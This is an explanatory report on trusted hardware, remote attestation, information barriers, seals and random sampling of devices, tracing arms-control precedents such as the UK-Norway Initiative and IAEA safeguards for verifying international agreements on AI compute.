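# Trusted Hardware and Remote Attestation as Precedents for Verifying International Technology Agreements

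## What trusted hardware can prove to another state

Trusted hardware is electronic equipment whose reports a distant party can rely on even though someone else holds it. It resists tampering or shows traces of it, and it signs its reports with a secret key that whoever has the equipment cannot easily extract. Payment cards and the digital tachographs that record truck drivers' hours in Europe work this way. Cloud companies rent out computers whose processors give customers signed evidence of which program is running, and nuclear inspectors leave sealed instruments in other countries' plants. States that agree to limit their use of advanced computing could borrow from all of these, since each will want evidence that the others comply.

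The host is the state or company on whose premises the equipment stands, and the monitor is the state or international body that relies on its reports. The monitor has difficulty trusting those reports because the host has a reason to falsify them, owns the building, supplies the power and can take the equipment apart unobserved. The host, in turn, must accept, next to some of its most valuable secrets, a sealed device that a rival helped to design and that sends messages out of the building. *Nuclear Arms Control at Sandia* (DeLand, 2015), a briefing from one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, states that host and inspector both need to be sure that the equipment does its monitoring job "and nothing else".

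Arms control has come close to that standard with simple equipment. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, but one banned Soviet missile was nearly the same size as another that the treaty allowed. The United States therefore monitored the gate of the missile factory at Votkinsk, where light beams measured the outline of each vehicle that left. Vehicles too small to hold a banned missile could leave, and larger ones went through further checks, including an X-ray system. The beams showed the size of passing vehicles and very little else about the factory, and the system stayed in service for more than twenty years. But inspectors usually operate such equipment themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, which is too many to post an inspector beside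 every rack, so equipment for computing would have to work mostly unattended.

### What an agreement on computing might ask for

Most proposals put their limits on chips because chips, unlike data or algorithms, are physical objects that a monitor can count and locate. Of the eight proposed AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations, and four require an authority's approval before a developer trains a model. Some also set a compute threshold, often a total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), above which the rules apply. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* also lists compliance with safety tests among the things a monitor could check now or soon. A monitor might therefore want evidence that the declared chips are still in the declared building, that no training run went over the limit, or that a developer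 ran the agreed tests before releasing a model.

Governments and laboratories were discussing limits of this kind in late 2026. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international "Manchester Compact" that would let independent experts check how developers manage risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) noted that this would need the participation of the United States and China. The same day, OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) had already proposed a plan for his company, Anthropic, and its competitors that ends with coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, and he listed verifying compliance among its difficulties.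 His more immediate step is to place outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's. That suits companies under one government, but rival states may not find an evaluator they all trust, and the UN board thinks hardware is most attractive in that situation.

How much hardware can help verify a limit depends on how the parties word it. One OpenAI proposal, which Kaplan (2026) discusses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, would base "common limits" partly on a model's loss, a measure of how well it predicts text. A chip can count operations, but measuring loss requires testing the trained model. Hardware can still help with that test. The UN board describes an arrangement in which both sides review a testing program, one side supplies a secret model, the other supplies secret questions, and the processor releases only the result. A rule about a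 model's inner workings would be much harder to check, because even developers cannot yet reliably interpret them.

### The basic tools

A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for SHA-256, a common standard. The same file always yields the same number, changing one letter yields an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A hash therefore serves as a file's fingerprint. A software measurement is the hash a device computes of the program it has loaded, and the reference value is the hash the monitor expects from the approved program.

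A digital signature uses two linked numbers, a private key that the device keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. The device computes the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. The signature does not prove that the message is true. If someone puts lead in front of a radiation detector, for example, the detector will still produce a validly signed reading of zero. A public key also does not show which device it belongs to, so a certificate authority signs a statement that links each public key to a particular device.

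A signature remains valid as a message ages, so a host could record a good report and replay it later. To prevent this, the monitor sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, with each request. The device must include the nonce in the report it signs, so a report with the right nonce must have been signed after the monitor sent the request.

Every chain of checks ends in something the monitor must trust without verifying. In trusted hardware this is the root of trust, the key and circuitry on which all later checks depend and which nothing else in the device can verify. A trusted execution environment (TEE), which builds on the root of trust, is a part of the processor isolated from the rest of the machine. Even the owner's software cannot read or change the code and data inside it. As Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*,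 many designs encrypt whatever leaves the processor for the memory chips. The operating system still moves this data but can read only ciphertext, although it can observe which parts of memory the program uses and when.

Remote attestation combines these pieces. The monitor sends a nonce *n*. The device, which hashed its software as it started, returns the measurement *m* and the nonce under a single signature, Sign(*k*, *m* ‖ *n*), where ‖ means "joined to" and *k* is a private key that certificates trace back to the root of trust. The monitor checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce, then compares *m* with the reference value. If everything matches, the monitor has evidence that a genuine device started with the approved program. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the quality of that evidence depends on how the TEE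 is built, whether the list of reference values is up to date, and how trustworthy the hardware vendor is. The evidence also covers only the moment the device started, so an attacker who finds a flaw in the approved program may still take control of it afterward. A correct report from one machine also gives no information about any other machine.

All this assumes that the private key stays inside the device, so the enclosure matters as much as the mathematics. Tamper resistance makes intrusion hard, for instance with hardened casing or resin over the circuits, but it only delays an intruder, and a host state may have years to work on the device. Tamper evidence makes intrusion leave visible traces, as a broken seal does. It is useless until an inspector returns to look, but the traces carry some weight under a treaty because a host with sole custody of the device cannot easily blame anyone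 else. Tamper response works without an inspection by making the device erase its secrets when it senses an intrusion, for example when a drill cuts a fine wire mesh under the casing. An accident or a power failure can also trigger the erasure, leaving the parties with a dead device and a dispute about who was responsible.

### Host, monitor and manufacturer

The Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation, which *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) summarises, divides the work among an attester that produces evidence, a verifier that evaluates it and a relying party that acts on the result. In a treaty, the device on the host's premises is the attester and the monitor is the relying party. The monitor would be wise to also act as verifier, or at least to choose who does.

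The manufacturer has only a minor place among these roles, but a treaty would have to account for it. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA each run the certificate authority for their own chips, and they either generate the keys or control how the keys get onto the chips. As Gloria Z points out, anyone who holds a chip's key, or who can certify a new one, could in principle produce valid reports about any software without having the chip. If the manufacturer is under the host's jurisdiction, the monitor has to consider whether the host's government could order it to forge reports. If it is under the monitor's jurisdiction, the host has to worry about a hidden channel for espionage and forged evidence of a violation that never happened. All three companies are American, so under an agreement between the United States and China, China would face the first problem when monitoring the United States and the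 second when being monitored. The manufacturer also wants to sell chips and keep its designs secret, while the host and the monitor would like to inspect those designs closely.

Arms control distinguishes the assurance that each side needs. Authentication convinces the monitor that a device's readings can be trusted, and certification convinces the host that the device is safe and leaks no secrets. These goals conflict because a monitor gains confidence from detailed data and from taking equipment home to examine, both of which can expose the host's secrets. One solution is an information barrier, which is a set of equipment and procedures that measures something secret and releases only an agreed answer, such as pass or fail. The barrier protects the host, but it also hides from the monitor the raw data that might have exposed a fake. For AI chips, the UN board thinks that several states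 would have to audit the hardware and software jointly before anyone could be confident that they contain no back doors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is one attempt to avoid depending on hardware that both sides must trust.

### Commercial attackers and states

A company can weigh the money it would lose in a security breach against the price of preventing one. A payment card is secure enough if breaking it costs more than a thief can steal with it. When some cards fail anyway, the bank refunds its customers, cancels the cards and issues better ones. Cloud computing follows a similar logic. Its designers mean to stop a dishonest operator or an administrator with too much access, who would work mainly through software. Locked cages and cameras around the machines protect against many physical attacks.

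Under a treaty, the state being inspected controls the cages and cameras that protect the hardware. It may also have its own chip laboratories and intelligence services, and influence over the companies that made the device. It can buy a hundred copies of the same chip and destroy ninety-nine of them while practicing an attack. If it extracts a key, it can keep this secret until the key is worth using, whereas a thief eventually has to spend the stolen money, which alerts the bank. Gloria Z counts tapping the wires between processor and memory among the easier attacks for such an opponent, and doubts that companies gain much commercially from defending against it.

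This gets worse over time, because a processor that nobody could break when the parties chose it may be easy to break long before the treaty ends. Treaties can last for decades, and replacing agreed equipment means negotiating again. DeLand noted that radiation detectors from the 1987 treaty were still in use under New START, a US-Russian arms treaty, nearly thirty years later.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes commercial remote attestation as available in the near term, but attestation good enough for governance as still needing research. Some of the experts whom the UN board consulted thought hardware verification between states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it was totally impossible.

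Trusted hardware probably needs only to be secure enough that attacking it is not a host's best way to cheat, even if it can be broken. A host that wants to cheat will compare an attack on the device with its other options, such as a hidden data centre, and choose whichever is cheapest and least likely to be discovered. How secure the hardware must be therefore depends on the rest of the agreement, including what happens to a host that gets caught.

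### The designer's steps

Designing such an arrangement involves six tasks, and their order matters. A host that can open the device and copy the key can forge its signatures, and a software check is worth little if the host can forge the signature on it.

1. Agree on the device. Host and monitor settle what it measures and what it may release, and each satisfies itself that the object delivered matches the design.
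2. Protect it. The device will spend nearly all its life in the host's hands, so the parties choose a mixture of resistance, evidence and response, and decide who inspects it and how often.
3. Authenticate its data. The device signs every report. The harder questions are who generates the keys, who certifies them and who may replace one that fails.
4. Check its software. The monitor needs to know which program produced the report, and also that this program does what the parties agreed.
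5. Judge what a break would take, in money, skill, time and access. A break that opens one device is a nuisance, while one that opens every device of the same model could end the agreement, so this step includes a plan for recovery.
6. Tie its reports to the real activity. This covers the detector behind the lead sheet, and it also covers completeness, the condition that every relevant device or activity has been declared. Gloria Z gives a rough calculation for a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the host diverts one per cent of that capacity, it has 10¹⁷ operations per second to itself, and in under four months it reaches 10²⁴, the strict threshold in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Every attestation that the monitor received in those months could have been genuine.

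## Agreeing on a device that both sides trust

A monitor has to authenticate a device before relying on it, and a host has to certify the device before letting it in. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) point out in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that either job is fairly easy on its own, but both parties want to do theirs last and in private. Suppose the monitor builds a radiation detector, tests it at home and brings it to the host's weapons plant. The host will want to open it to look for a hidden transmitter. Once the host has had the detector alone for a week, the monitor cannot be sure that it is still the same detector. If the monitor takes it away to check, the host has to certify it again.

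*Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a Sandia National Laboratories paper by Brotz, treats equipment as supplied by whichever party last had sole control of it. If the host buys an ordinary commercial detector and stores it until the inspectors arrive, the detector counts as host-supplied, even if the seller is reputable.

Both parties want a device that does only what they agreed on, so they want very similar designs. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron list principles that serve both sides, including simple modular construction, parts that anyone can inspect, no secrets left in the device once the power is off, and documentation complete enough for an outsider to build a copy. Neither side will accept a "black box" from the other. Even with a perfect design, the parties would still not know whether a particular device was built to that design or had been changed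 since.

### How a secret measurement becomes a coloured light

Engineers have worked on this problem in nuclear warhead verification for more than thirty years. Before a host dismantles a warhead under a treaty, the monitor needs evidence that the sealed container holds a real one. Otherwise the host could dismantle a dummy and keep the weapon. Plutonium emits gamma rays, some of which pass through the container, and a detector outside can count them and sort them by energy. The resulting graph, called a gamma spectrum, has peaks at energies characteristic of each isotope (a form of an element with a particular atomic mass).

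The spectrum is good evidence, but the host cannot show it to anyone. It depends on the object's composition, mass and shape, and British scientists who measured their own country's warheads concluded that someone might be able to work out the design from such data. If the inspectors come from a country without nuclear weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the host from helping them learn how to make one.

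An information barrier solves the host's problem by keeping the spectrum inside the instrument. Britain and Norway built one in which a germanium detector records the energy of each gamma ray and an electronic unit assembles the spectrum. Software then checks whether the spectrum matches what the host has declared. A green light comes on if it does and a red one if it doesn't, and the unit immediately deletes the data.

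A green light gives the monitor only weak evidence. A box containing only a battery and a green bulb would give the same result for a genuine warhead, and so would a working instrument with a hidden switch that lets the host turn the light green at will. The monitor therefore has to rely entirely on what it knows about the box.

Designers have tried two kinds of test inside the barrier. An attribute test checks agreed properties, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. A template test compares the object's spectrum with one recorded earlier from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one that inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile. Template tests can use cheaper detectors and take minutes, while attribute tests may take hours. But the template is secret, and someone has to store it so that the monitor can't read it and the host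 can't change it.

### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants around the world, studied how the agency could verify plutonium from dismantled weapons. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, a history from the London research group VERTIC, recount that the experts reviewed every measurement method they could think of. All of them could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data, so the parties chose an information barrier with three attributes:

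- plutonium is present;
- the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is 0.1 or less, which distinguishes weapons-grade material from the plutonium in spent reactor fuel;
- the mass is above a minimum that the parties set for each facility.

High-resolution gamma measurements detected plutonium and determined its isotope ratio. The experts combined these measurements with neutron multiplicity counting, which detects neutrons arriving in groups, to find the plutonium's mass. They built and demonstrated a prototype, but the equipment was complex. One American system that supported the initiative used four computers to collect data from the detectors and a fifth to combine them (Kütt and Glaser, 2019, *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*).

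The working group's closing summary reported "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. This seems too generous, because the group had not settled how an inspector could know that nobody had tampered with the equipment beforehand. It had considered letting the IAEA build the system and the two states review it, but the review might take as long as 18 months. The group preferred to have the states build several copies, after which the IAEA would take a sample away for examination and seal the rest. It also left open what would happen after a red light, including the status of the remaining items.

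The project ended for political reasons before anyone had to answer these questions. The United States wanted to submit whole plutonium cores from warheads, while Russia wanted to melt its cores into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA could not get permission from Moscow to negotiate an agreement. New governments in both countries had other priorities, and a separate US-Russian agreement on plutonium in 2000 drew attention away from the project.

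### Britain and Norway build one together

The UK-Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, was the first attempt by a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them to develop equipment that both could trust. Britain could not legally share weapon secrets with Norway, so the partners had to keep the whole design unclassified, which suited a device that both sides were supposed to understand completely.

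They agreed on one design and built two prototypes from it, one at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment and the other at two Norwegian institutes. The instrument ran on batteries and used ordinary commercial components in separate modules. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and could then examine the one removed. After the measurement, they could still in principle check every module except the one that had processed the secret data.

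The partners tried out the prototypes in June 2009, in a mock weapons plant in Norway. They swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear power and Britain the inspector, and used a cobalt-60 source in place of plutonium. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) reported that the inspectors used the barrier four times and confirmed the presence of the source each time. But the host supplied all the equipment inside the plant, its staff took the measurements, and the players only pretended to authenticate and certify the instruments. Nobody tried to cheat. The exercise therefore tested the procedure for using a barrier, but provided little evidence about whether a suspicious inspector should trust one.

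Another exercise, at the British establishment in December 2010, revealed a problem that improving the instrument could not have solved. For security reasons, the host would not explain how it had built the warhead container, so the inspectors could not judge whether the container or something else in the building might fool the detector. They left without a suitable inspection strategy.

By then the team was developing the barrier to measure real plutonium. The new test checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold, so the host would not have to reveal the exact ratio. In autumn 2012 the team took the instrument to Dounreay, a licensed nuclear site in Scotland, and measured plutonium samples of several hundred grams with a range of isotope ratios. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear authority, were present. The team then changed the analysis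 to make it more accurate, and in 2014 it tested the new version on internationally recognised standard samples. It used the results to estimate how often the instrument would wrongly pass or fail a sample under laboratory conditions.

The team also wrote two versions of the software to find out which would be easier to authenticate. One was in Ada, a programming language that is fairly easy to read but needs a compiler to translate it for the machine, so the inspector has to trust the compiler as well. The other was in assembly code, which is tedious to read but corresponds closely to the instructions that the processor carries out.

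*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes the resulting device as a research tool that would be challenging to use in the field. In the laboratory, the team knew the composition of each sample and could tell when the light was wrong. An inspector with a sealed container does not know the composition, and the partners were still working out how much confidence a green light should give in that case. Finding weapons-grade plutonium in a container also does not prove that it holds a warhead. The partners called this the initialisation problem, and no measurement in their exercises solved it.

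Later work pointed to weaknesses in the analysis too. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK*, re-examined data from the instrument's development and reported preliminary signs of discrepancies in how the software fitted the peaks. They also thought the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation, and they examined how other radioactive sources might spoil the result. They could do this because the project had published its algorithm, which is a good reason to publish one. But it is a concern that the problems turned up after two friendly governments had spent years on a fairly small instrument.

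### An inspection instrument from the 1970s

In Kütt and Glaser's judgement, nobody had by 2019 demonstrated a barrier that a host would allow near a classified object and whose result an inspector would believe. They blamed the electronics of earlier prototypes, which had used commercial operating systems, processors with millions of transistors and chips with secret designs. Their own group had built one of these prototypes. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, by Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser, describes an instrument that cost about $700 and used a small modern computer running Linux, but the computer's manufacturer had not published the full hardware design.

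The replacement was an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. Kütt and Glaser added two circuit boards, one to supply high voltage to a standard sodium-iodide detector and the other to turn the detector's pulses into numbers. The instrument uses the template method and works as follows:

1. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at a typical 2,000 per second, and sorts them into 256 energy channels.
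2. Welding rods containing thorium, wrapped around the detector, produce a peak at a known energy. The program finds this peak and adjusts the energy scale to match.
3. The program merges the channels into 12 broad bins and compares the count *M* in each bin with the count *T* in the template. It calculates χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² / *T*, a sum that grows as the two spectra diverge.
4. If χ² is below a threshold, the object passes.

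The host and monitor would have to negotiate the threshold. A low threshold would reject genuine warheads that differ slightly in age or manufacture, and a high one would accept objects that only resemble a warhead. Kütt and Glaser arbitrarily set it at 100 for the demonstration.

They made a template from a cobalt-60 source, then measured that source 150 times alone and 150 times with a weak caesium-137 source added to represent a false warhead. The χ² values of the two groups were clearly separate. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes and uses less than 1,500 bytes of working memory, so a patient inspector could read all of it.

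Kütt and Glaser give two main reasons to trust old hardware. The processor is so limited that hiding an exploitable function in it would be extremely difficult. It is also implausible that someone in the 1970s added a back door that would defeat a warhead inspection using equipment nobody had yet designed, and that the back door stayed hidden for more than forty years. It also helps that enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors.

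The argument from age only works if the chips are old. Manufacturers still make the 6502, so a host could substitute a recent copy with added circuitry. Kütt and Glaser suggest confirming a chip's age or origin, or comparing it with the known circuit under an X-ray microscope, but they had not yet done either. The two added boards are also new, and a host might find them easier to tamper with. The tests used small laboratory sources, so they show that a 1 MHz processor can do the calculation, but not how well the method would tell real warheads apart.

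### Why this does not carry over to modern processors

A current AI chip has none of these advantages. An inspector checking one transistor per second could go through the 6502 in about 70 minutes, but would need more than 300 years for a chip with ten billion transistors. A modern processor also has plenty of spare capacity for hiding a function, and a manufacturer designing one today knows that governments are discussing how to monitor such chips.

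An old chip would also be too slow to follow an AI chip's computation. Kütt and Glaser's instrument needs about 50 microseconds to record one gamma ray, so it could handle at most 20,000 events per second, while a single AI chip performs around 10¹⁵ operations per second. A 6502 could perhaps monitor a door sensor in a data centre instead.

Brotz expects treaty equipment to become more complex, because future agreements will require it to do more and because adding software is often cheaper than improving a sensor. X-rays and visual inspection can confirm how a simple circuit is put together, but not what a programmable chip will do. Brotz proposes checking such equipment at each stage of development. The parties would first agree on a complete list of permitted functions. They would then check the circuit diagram against the list, the physical layout against the approved diagram, and the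 finished board against the approved layout.

This method is sensible, but it relies on telling whether two circuit descriptions specify the same function. That is less certain than an exact comparison with an approved copy, which can be very reliable, and Brotz notes that in many cases the tools for it are still being researched or do not exist. The manufacturer must also open up its development process, which may be harder to arrange for a commercial AI chip than for a detector that two governments commissioned.

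In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue that information barriers make inspection systems more complex and harder for either side to trust. To depend less on the electronics, they propose a measurement that needs as little of a barrier as possible.

### Who should supply the equipment

The supplier starts with an advantage, because it knows what it put into the device. The table compares the three arrangements.

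| Supplier | What the other side has to do | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The host examines the device before admitting it | The monitor loses sole control during the examination, which can take many months | Most IAEA inspections |
| Host | The monitor examines the device or an identical copy | The host often allows little access, and none after a secret measurement | The 2009 exercise in Norway |
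| Both jointly | Each side checks the finished copies against the shared design | It is slow and expensive, and someone must still hold the device last | The UK-Norway information barrier |

Equipment supplied by the monitor works for the IAEA largely because much of what it measures is not secret. The host is likely to insist on using its own equipment near a warhead. *Defining the Questions*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper by Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, assumes that the host will supply and handle the instrument, and that nothing that has recorded classified data will ever leave the country. An AI company might take a similar view of a device that has processed its model.

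Joint development looks like the best of the three for a treaty between rivals. The engineers on both sides know why each part is there, and either party can veto a design it dislikes. But experience with it is limited and comes mostly from allies. A report by the US nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, on fifteen years of work with Britain describes a radiation monitor that the two countries were building together and growing support for joint development. The two allies can legally exchange warhead secrets, so they could test barriers on real weapons without a leak being disastrous, which the United States and China could not do.

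MacArthur, Hauck and Thron also assume that both parties want the agreement to succeed. They expect reciprocity to restrain a host, because the host will be the monitor on the next visit and will want fair treatment. That restraint is missing when only one side has anything to inspect, which might be the case in an AI agreement between a state with large data centres and one without.

### Choosing copies at random

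Even when both sides design a device together, each wants to be the last to inspect it in private, because the other could tamper with it afterward. *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, describes a way to give each side most of what it wants. The host certifies several identical copies of the device. The monitor chooses one at random for the measurement and takes one or more others home to dismantle. The copy used for the measurement stays with the host, and the copies the monitor takes home have never been exposed to secret information.

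Suppose the monitor takes apart 10 of 20 devices and the parties use one of the other 10. Each device is equally likely to be chosen, so if the host has altered one, there is a 5 per cent chance that it goes into use, a 50 per cent chance that the monitor takes it apart and discovers the alteration, and a 45 per cent chance that it sits unused in storage.

If the host alters two devices, both have to escape dismantling. The first has a 10/20 chance of escaping and, if it does, the second has a 9/19 chance, so the chance that both escape is about 23.7 per cent. Two of the ten surviving devices are then altered, so the chance of using one of them is 2/10. The chance that both escape and one is used is therefore 23.7 per cent times 0.2, or about 4.7 per cent.

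In general, with *N* devices, of which the host alters *k* and the monitor dismantles *m*, the chance that an altered device goes into use undetected is

P = [C(*N* − *k*, *m*) / C(*N*, *m*)] × *k* / (*N* − *m*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* objects from *a*. The part in square brackets is the chance that all the dismantled devices are clean. The rest is the chance that the one in use is then an altered one. For 20 devices with 10 dismantled, the results are:

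| Altered devices | Monitor discovers an alteration | Altered device in use, undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 89.5% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 0.8% |

The host's best strategy is to alter a single device, and even then it is ten times as likely to be caught as to succeed. If it tried this in ten separate selections, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of getting an altered device into use at least once, but a 99.9 per cent chance of being caught at least once. Whether those odds deter the host depends on what happens when the monitor finds an altered device.

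Dismantling many devices matters mainly because it stops the host from altering many. If the monitor dismantled only one of the 20, the host could alter ten and have a 26 per cent chance of success. The monitor does not always have to destroy half the stock. In a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, of which the host has altered 100, dismantling 100 chips at random would miss every altered one about 36 per cent of the time. Dismantling 300 would cut this to about 5 per cent.

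All these figures assume that taking a device apart reveals the alteration. If it does not, the host can alter all 20 devices and succeed every time, and inspecting more of them does not help the monitor. A flaw in the shared design, or one introduced by the chip factory, would be in every copy. Random selection therefore offers little protection against a manufacturer's back door, which is what China would worry about in American chips. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues argue that a well-equipped laboratory can completely reverse-engineer a component given enough time, so it matters more that the component is small enough to ship home than that it is simple. That may be true of a detector module, but it is much more doubtful for a processor with billions of transistors.

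The choice also has to be random in practice. Hauck and colleagues consulted an organisational psychologist and research on stage magic, and found several ways for a host to steer inspectors' choices. People in a hurry tend to take whatever is easiest to reach, or the unit with the longest power cord. They can also fail to notice someone swapping an object in front of them, particularly if a fire alarm or the arrival of a birthday cake distracts them. Inspectors can take simple precautions: roll dice, choose all the copies they need at once, decide only afterward which one to dismantle, and immediately put each copy into a tamper-evident container.

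After that, the monitor has to make sure nobody swaps or alters either copy. One has to go to the monitor's laboratory, while the other stays in the host's building until the measurement is over, possibly for a long time and with no inspector in the room.

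## Protecting equipment left in the other side's hands

The IAEA has left equipment unattended at nuclear plants in the countries it inspects since the 1960s. Its inspectors count and measure the uranium or plutonium, seal the containers, check the cameras and leave, perhaps for three months. If the seals and cameras later show that nobody touched the material, the inspectors don't have to measure it all again. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. Richter explains in *Containment and Surveillance* that seals and cameras can only register anomalies, and that the treaties make them an aid to accounting for the material. They matter more where accounting is impractical, as with spent fuel in thick casks that nobody intends to reopen.

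The IAEA had about 55,600 registered items of equipment at its headquarters and in 59 states at the end of June 2025, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Together they cost over €259 million, or roughly €4,700 each, and they include laboratory and computer equipment as well as the instruments in the plants. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) lists more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, with 400 radiation and other sensors by one count and 700 by another. In 2014, the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* listed 1,250 cameras in 33 countries.

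### Seals

An IAEA seal makes it hard to open a container and close it again without leaving a trace, though anyone with wire cutters can remove the seal. The most common type is a metal cap that the agency adapted in 1966 from a seal used by the US tax authorities. The inspector threads a wire through the container's fastening and secures the ends inside the cap. Before issuing the seal, the agency records the random scratches on the cap's inner surface. On the next visit the inspector fits a new seal and takes the old one back to headquarters in Vienna, where staff check that the scratches match. In 2016 they were checking about 16,000 seals a year.

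Nobody knows whether the seal was intact until it reaches Vienna, so the agency is gradually replacing it with one that inspectors can check on the spot. They can already do this with the COBRA seal, whose loop is a bundle of optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shining through the bundle makes a unique pattern. The inspector photographs the pattern and compares it with a new photograph at each visit.

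Electronic seals also record when they were opened. One model sends pulses of light through a fibre loop at short intervals and stores the time and duration of every opening. Plant staff can then open a container while the inspector is away, and the inspector later compares the seal's record with the work the plant declared. But electronic seals need batteries and cost more than passive seals, and the agency has used far fewer of them. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013) estimates that around 2006 the agency used 30,000 passive seals a year and 2,000 active ones.

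Guarding a hall full of casks may be easier than sealing each one. By the end of 2024, the IAEA had laser curtains, which detect anyone entering a defined area, at five facilities in four states. Designers of a data centre monitoring system would face the same choice between sealing each server and guarding the room.

### Enclosures and cameras

A seal on a cabinet door doesn't show whether someone has cut through the cabinet's walls. Tamper-indicating enclosures are meant to reveal tampering with the rest of the container. Some have glass or ceramic bodies that shatter, others have a surface layer that is hard to repair invisibly, and others have optical fibres running through the walls. Smartt and Gastelum (2015), in *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey*, found that researchers had paid less attention to enclosures than to seals. They also thought that new technology available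 to attackers had put people who verify seals and enclosures at a disadvantage.

A surface that shows every mark will also pick up marks from ordinary work in an industrial plant, and an inspector may not be able to see the back of a large cabinet. Sensors inside the walls avoid these problems, but they need power and a record that nobody can reset. Detecting tampering is harder still when the host owns the container, as would usually be the case with server racks, because the host may not let the inspector coat or alter it. One solution is to measure the electrical properties of the container's metal on the first visit and check for changes later.

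The IAEA's current cameras combine several of these protections. Fournier describes a tamper-indicating housing, batteries that run the camera for long periods without the plant's power, and a protected core that holds the image sensor and the cryptographic keys. The camera signs its pictures inside this core, so ordinary computers can store and transmit them. It takes still pictures at intervals from one second to more than ten minutes.

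The right interval between pictures depends on how quickly someone could remove the material. Inspectors also need two pictures of a moving object to tell which way it went. If a crane takes 20 minutes to move a cask, a picture every ten minutes is enough, or about 13,000 in 90 days. Someone could carry an AI chip past the camera in less than a minute. A picture every ten seconds would be enough to record this, but would add up to nearly 780,000 over the same period. Richter reports that recording only when the scene changes can reduce the number by a factor of up to 20. By 2025, the IAEA had also approved image-recognition software for reviewing pictures at seven Canadian facilities.

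Cameras cannot detect radiation or see inside pipes, so the agency adds other sensors. In January 2016, it installed a device at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant that measured the uranium gas flowing through a pipe. A gamma-ray detector gave the amount of uranium-235, and pressure and temperature sensors gave the total amount of uranium. The ratio of the two is the enrichment level, which inspectors could otherwise learn only by taking samples.

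About 420 of the IAEA's 1,250 cameras were connected to headquarters in 2014. A connection lets the agency notice a failing device early and collect data without sending inspectors. During the war in Ukraine, unattended and remote systems helped the agency maintain continuity of knowledge at plants its inspectors had difficulty reaching. The IAEA reported that its surveillance systems, electronic seals and other field systems worked in more than 99.9 per cent of uses in the year to June 2025. But hosts can be wary of remote connections, particularly if the agency also wants to use them to update its software. Somebody still has to visit to replace batteries and examine the enclosures.

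### Devices that erase their keys

Payment terminals hold keys that protect customers' PINs, and banks leave them in shops where a dishonest employee may have all night to work on them. In their own data centres, banks use hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant computers that store keys and calculate with them. Both kinds of device rely on tamper response, which means they erase their keys when sensors detect tampering, so a thief gets nothing useful. A backup battery usually keeps the sensors running when the main power is off.

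The main standard for hardware security modules is FIPS 140, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The current version, FIPS 140-3, dates from 2019 and has four levels. Their physical requirements are, in simplified form:

| Level | Physical protection | Result of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | No required response |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | Traces remain for someone to find |
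| 3 | A strong enclosure with sensors on any covers and doors | Opening a cover erases the keys |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole module | Entry from any direction erases the keys |

A Level 4 module also has to shut down or erase its keys if the temperature or voltage leaves the safe range, since attackers can use abnormal conditions to cause errors.

Payment card industry rules require a terminal to stop working and erase its secrets when someone penetrates it. Test laboratories look for the easiest attack and score it by the time, skill, knowledge and equipment it takes, and a terminal fails if the score is too low. Approvals expire, so manufacturers cannot sell the same design forever. The industry supplements erasure with checks by shops, which must keep a list of their terminals, inspect them regularly and train staff to notice a substitute.

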